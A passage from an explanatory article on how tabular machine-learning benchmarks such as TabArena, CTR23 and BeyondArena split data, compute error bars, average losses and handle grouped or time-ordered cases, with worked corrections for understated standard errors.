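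Under this rule, a method trains on about 9,000 cases from a dataset of 9,999, but on only about 6,700 from a dataset of 10,001. If errors are Gaussian, the noise from a test set of 3,300 cases is fairly small, about 2.5% of the mean squared error. But a single split can't measure the variation between training sets. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) still uses the suite, reporting an average rank over 33 of its datasets.

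*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public leaderboard that its maintainers keep updating. It started with 51 datasets, 13 of them for regression, and *TabAbax* (2026) lists the same numbers in November 2026. TabArena repeats 3-fold cross-validation ten times for datasets with fewer than 2,500 cases and three times for larger ones, which gives 30 or 9 splits. The organisers fix the splits in advance (*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, 2026), so every method uses the same training and test sets.

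TabArena tunes each method separately on every split, but always from the same 200 randomly drawn settings. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents them from studying the variance due to the random search. Most of the leaderboard's predictors average eight models, each trained on seven eighths of the training set. "LightGBM" on the leaderboard is therefore an ensemble of at least eight models, a different method from LightGBM trained once.

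*Beyond IID* (2026) extends TabArena to a benchmark called BeyondArena, with 142 datasets, 44 of them for regression. It uses 60 splits for each of the smallest datasets. Because the experiments cost about $50,000, the paper also offers a reduced version that uses selected splits and needs a fifth of the computing. Using only the first split of each dataset takes even less computing and gives a similar overall ranking, but the results for individual datasets are much less stable.

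Ash, Wognum and colleagues (2025) give guidelines for drug discovery in *Practically Significant Method Comparison Protocols for Machine Learning*. They recommend five repeats of 5-fold cross-validation for datasets of 500 to 100,000 molecules, with a new validation set for tuning in each of the 25 runs. They reject comparisons on a single split, which they liken to a laboratory experiment with one replicate, and advise changing the seed along with the data.

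The table compares the four protocols. Its last column gives the factor by which a researcher would underestimate the standard error by treating the splits as independent, if the training set and seed had no effect on the losses.

| Protocol | Splits per dataset | Same in every split | Reported uncertainty | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI (Hernández-Lobato and Adams) | 20 random 90/10 splits; fewer for the two largest | Network size | Standard error of the test RMSE | 1.8 |
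| CTR23 (Fischer) | 10 × 10-fold, 10-fold or one hold-out | Set by the user | Set by the user | 3.3 for 10 × 10-fold, none for 10-fold |
| TabArena (Erickson and colleagues) | 10 × 3-fold or 3 × 3-fold | The 200 candidate settings | 95% interval for a rating across datasets | 3.8 or 2.0 |
| Molecules (Ash and colleagues) | 5 × 5-fold, with a new validation set each time | Set by the user | Interval for the difference between two methods | 2.4 |

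All four also reuse one dataset throughout, so its peculiarities never average out.

### What the plus-or-minus figure means

The UCI standard error is the standard deviation of the 20 results divided by √20, which would be right if the splits were independent. With the Nadeau–Bengio correction for overlapping splits, the factor that multiplies the sample variance is

$$\frac{1}{20}+\frac{10}{90}=0.161$$

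instead of 0.05, so the standard error should be √(0.161/0.05), or about 1.8, times as large. On Boston housing, Hernández-Lobato and Adams report an RMSE of 3.01 ± 0.18 for their method and 3.23 ± 0.20 for a network trained in the ordinary way. The corrected figures are ± 0.32 and ± 0.35. Whether the gap of 0.21 is real depends on the standard error of the paired difference, which their table doesn't include.

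Repeated K-fold cross-validation needs a different correction, because every repeat tests each case exactly once. If the training set and seed had no effect on the losses, all the repeats would give the same average, and r repeats would be no more informative than one. The naive standard error, however, keeps shrinking. It is then too small by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{rK-1}{K-1}}$$

For one repeat, this is 1, so the naive formula is correct. For five repeats of 5-fold, it is √6, or 2.4.

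This affects the guidelines on molecules, in which Ash and colleagues call the 25 scores "sufficiently independent" and recommend a repeated-measures analysis of variance followed by Tukey's test, which corrects for comparing many pairs of methods. With only two methods, this reduces to a paired t test on 25 differences. If the two methods have the same expected loss, and their predictors barely change with the training set or the seed, the test would declare a significant difference in about 40% of experiments instead of 5%, because its threshold of 2.06 naive standard errors is only 0.84 true standard errors.

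Ash and colleagues found in an experiment that their scheme reasonably approximated the nested cross-validation of Bates and colleagues, which takes much more computation. This doesn't contradict the calculation, because the understatement factor is smaller for methods with noisy training. For stable methods such as ridge regression, it would be safer to average each case's losses over the five repeats and base the standard error on the spread of those averages across cases.

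Large differences will remain significant either way. On a solubility dataset of 2,173 compounds, Ash and colleagues found that a neural network's recall for soluble compounds was 0.17 higher than LightGBM's, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.19. An interval 2.4 times as wide would run from about 0.12 to 0.22. Small differences are more doubtful. *Beyond IID* reports that tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables and take a new training set as input, significantly outperform all other models on half of its datasets. Most of these results come from a signed-rank test that treats overlapping splits as independent, so the true share is probably lower.

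TabArena's main error bar describes a method's standing over the whole collection of datasets, not the uncertainty of its RMSE on any one of them. It is a 95% interval around the method's Elo rating, computed from 100 rounds of bootstrapping. Elo ratings are based on how often each method beats each other method, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning 10 times out of 11. In the first release, the top two methods had ratings of 1569 and 1552, with intervals of roughly ± 25. A lead of 17 points implies winning only 52% of comparisons. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) ranks its own model first on BeyondArena's randomly split classification datasets with a lead of 5 points and an interval of about ± 50, which is effectively a tie.

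### Averaging on the right scale

The UCI protocol averages root errors, although the square root belongs after all the averaging. In the earlier example, with mean squared errors of 1 and 9, averaging the roots gave 2 instead of 2.24. For equally large test sets, the gap follows from a simple identity:

$$\text{average MSE}=(\text{average RMSE})^2+\text{variance of the RMSE across splits}$$

In the example, the mean squared error of 5 is the square of the average RMSE, 4, plus the variance of the RMSE across splits, 1. Averaging root errors leaves out the variance, so it favours methods whose loss varies more from split to split. The variance is K − 1 times the square of the ordinary standard error, so readers can recover the mean squared error from any paper that reports the average RMSE and its standard error over K splits.

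The average RMSE can differ a lot from the root of the average squared error. On the yacht dataset, with 308 cases, Hernández-Lobato and Adams report average RMSEs of 1.18 ± 0.16 for ordinary training and 1.02 ± 0.05 for their own method. The roots of the average squared errors are 1.38 and 1.04. The gap between the methods roughly doubles because the ordinary network's errors varied much more across splits. On Boston housing, both methods' figures rise by only about 3%.

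R² has the same problem. It equals 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the test targets, and that variance changes from split to split. Suppose a method has a mean squared error of 4 on each of two splits, whose targets have variances of 5 and 20. Its R² is 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second, averaging 0.5. Computing R² from the average error and average variance instead gives 0.68. Eve and colleagues leave R² out of some of their calculations because it doesn't decompose over observations. It is better to average the squared errors first, then divide once by the target variance of the whole dataset.

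Benchmarks with many datasets have to convert losses measured in different units to a common scale. TabArena averages the RMSE over splits and then converts the result in several ways. Its normalised score gives 1 to the best method on a dataset and 0 to the median method, and replaces negative scores with 0, so a method that fails badly on a dataset scores the same as the median one. Another measure, improvability, is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than that of the method being scored.

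The order of averaging and comparing matters here too. Suppose that method A has errors of 10 and 20 on two splits and method B has 20 and 10. Averaging the errors first gives both methods an error of 15 and an improvability of 0%. BeyondArena instead compares each method with the best one on each split, and then averages. Both methods then have an improvability of 25%, although neither is better overall. Part of the improvability is therefore noise, which grows with the number of methods because the lowest error on each split is then more likely to be low by luck.

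All these scores also depend on which other methods are in the comparison, and they can rank methods differently. In TabArena's first release, a tuned ensemble of CatBoost models had a higher Elo rating than a tuned ensemble of ModernNCA networks (1489 against 1435) but a lower normalised score (0.433 against 0.444).

Ratings and ranks count wins, so they can hide rare failures. Eve and colleagues trained two language models to classify reviews and found that XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT in roughly 70–85% of single-split comparisons, but had a slightly lower average score because it occasionally failed to learn. A benchmark meant to estimate G(n) should therefore report the average loss on each dataset alongside any rating.

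### How common repetition is

Many published comparisons don't resample. Erickson and colleagues list the number of test splits in 13 earlier benchmarks for tabular data, most of them covering both classification and regression. Five used a single split for every dataset, and three others did so for some datasets. The remaining five used 3 or 10 splits for every dataset.

Repetition looks even rarer in applied work. Eve and colleagues cite an analysis of 220 systematic reviews of machine learning in healthcare, covering 10,963 studies from 2010 to 2023, in which fewer than 14% of the studies were reported to use cross-validation. They also cite a review of 62 studies of COVID-19 chest imaging. Most of those studies had a high risk of bias, and testing on a single hold-out set was one of the three main causes. Neither figure is specific to regression, and a study without cross-validation may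 still have a large test set. But many studies use small datasets. More than half of the 20% most used datasets on OpenML have fewer than 1,000 cases.

Conferences have tried to improve reporting through checklists. *standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025) traces changes in the checklist wording at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2023, authors had to say whether they reported error bars, for example "with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times". That example suggests the narrowest kind of error bar, which omits variation from the training set and the test cases. In 2024, NeurIPS asked authors to state clearly the "factors of variability that the error bars are capturing". The NeurIPS (2026) paper template still includes a checklist.

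Recht thinks it is worth checking whether a randomised method gives stable results, but he objects to the growing number of rules, which he calls "statistics creep". The rules are also fairly lenient, since the *paper information checklist* lets authors answer "no" with a proper justification, such as that error bars would take too much computation. But naming the sources of variation requires no extra computation, and without it a reader can't tell whether ± 0.01 reflects variation across seeds, splits or test cases.

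### When cases are grouped or ordered in time

CTR23 and the original TabArena exclude datasets with groups or a time order, so their random splits are at least consistent with the data. But grouped and time-ordered data are common in practice. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, who built the TabReD benchmark of industrial datasets, note that real-world data often drift over time, but many academic datasets lack the timestamps needed to test for this.

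The right split depends on the intended use. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two people working with the same bank transactions. One is looking for fraud among past transactions, so a random split is suitable. The other wants to block fraud as it happens, so they have to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. With a random split, a method could use information from the future and appear better than it would be in practice.

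A grouped split keeps all cases from one group together, such as all the photographs of one car in the earlier example. If the groups are hospitals, the test loss estimates performance at a new hospital. For molecules, Ash and colleagues suggest grouping by chemical structure, and note that cross-validation still works if the groups form folds of roughly equal size.

Grouping also changes the error bar, because the number of groups now limits the precision. Suppose there are H test hospitals with m patients each, the average loss varies between hospitals with variance $\sigma_G^2$, and individual losses within a hospital vary with variance $\sigma^2$. For a fixed predictor, the variance of the test loss is

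$$\frac{\sigma_G^2}{H}+\frac{\sigma^2}{Hm}$$

With 10 hospitals, 1,000 patients in each, $\sigma_G^2$ = 0.04 and $\sigma^2$ = 4, the standard error is 0.066. Treating all 10,000 patients as independent would give 0.020. Adding patients from the same hospitals would barely help, whereas doubling the number of hospitals would reduce the standard error by a factor of 1.4.

The type of split can change which method looks best. On two grouped datasets in *Beyond IID*, the rankings of methods under random and grouped splits had Kendall correlations of only 0.49 and 0.60. If there are no ties, about 26% and 20% of the pairs of methods swapped places. The two datasets were chosen as examples, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. The splits used for tuning seem to matter less. Replacing grouped or temporal validation splits with random ones left the average ranking unchanged, although the predictors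 did slightly worse.

Methods that lead on random splits don't always lead on other kinds of split. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its foundation model has the best overall results on BeyondArena, but that tuned ensembles of conventional networks do best on the grouped, temporal and large datasets. Dataset size explains part of this. *Beyond IID* modelled the rank of the best foundation model on each dataset and found that only grouped splits and having more than 100,000 training cases made a significant difference. Temporal splits made no significant difference once the analysis controlled for size.

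Benchmarks also differ in whether they give the model the group label. BeyondArena withholds it when each case has its own target, whereas the TabPFN-3.5 evaluation includes it. In *Beyond IID*, restoring the raw label column changed the ranking of methods substantially (the Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.43), so results from the two procedures are not directly comparable.

For temporal data, BeyondArena moves a cut-off date backwards to create several splits. At each date, it trains on everything earlier and tests on a fixed period afterwards. Earlier cut-offs leave smaller training sets, so the average mixes losses from different points on the learning curve. The benchmark limits this by dropping any split that trains on less than half of the data. The training sets are also nested, and the test periods may differ systematically, so the corrections for random splits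 don't apply. The spread between periods still shows how much the loss has changed over time. But if conditions are drifting, even a precise average over past periods can be a poor estimate of the loss in the next one.
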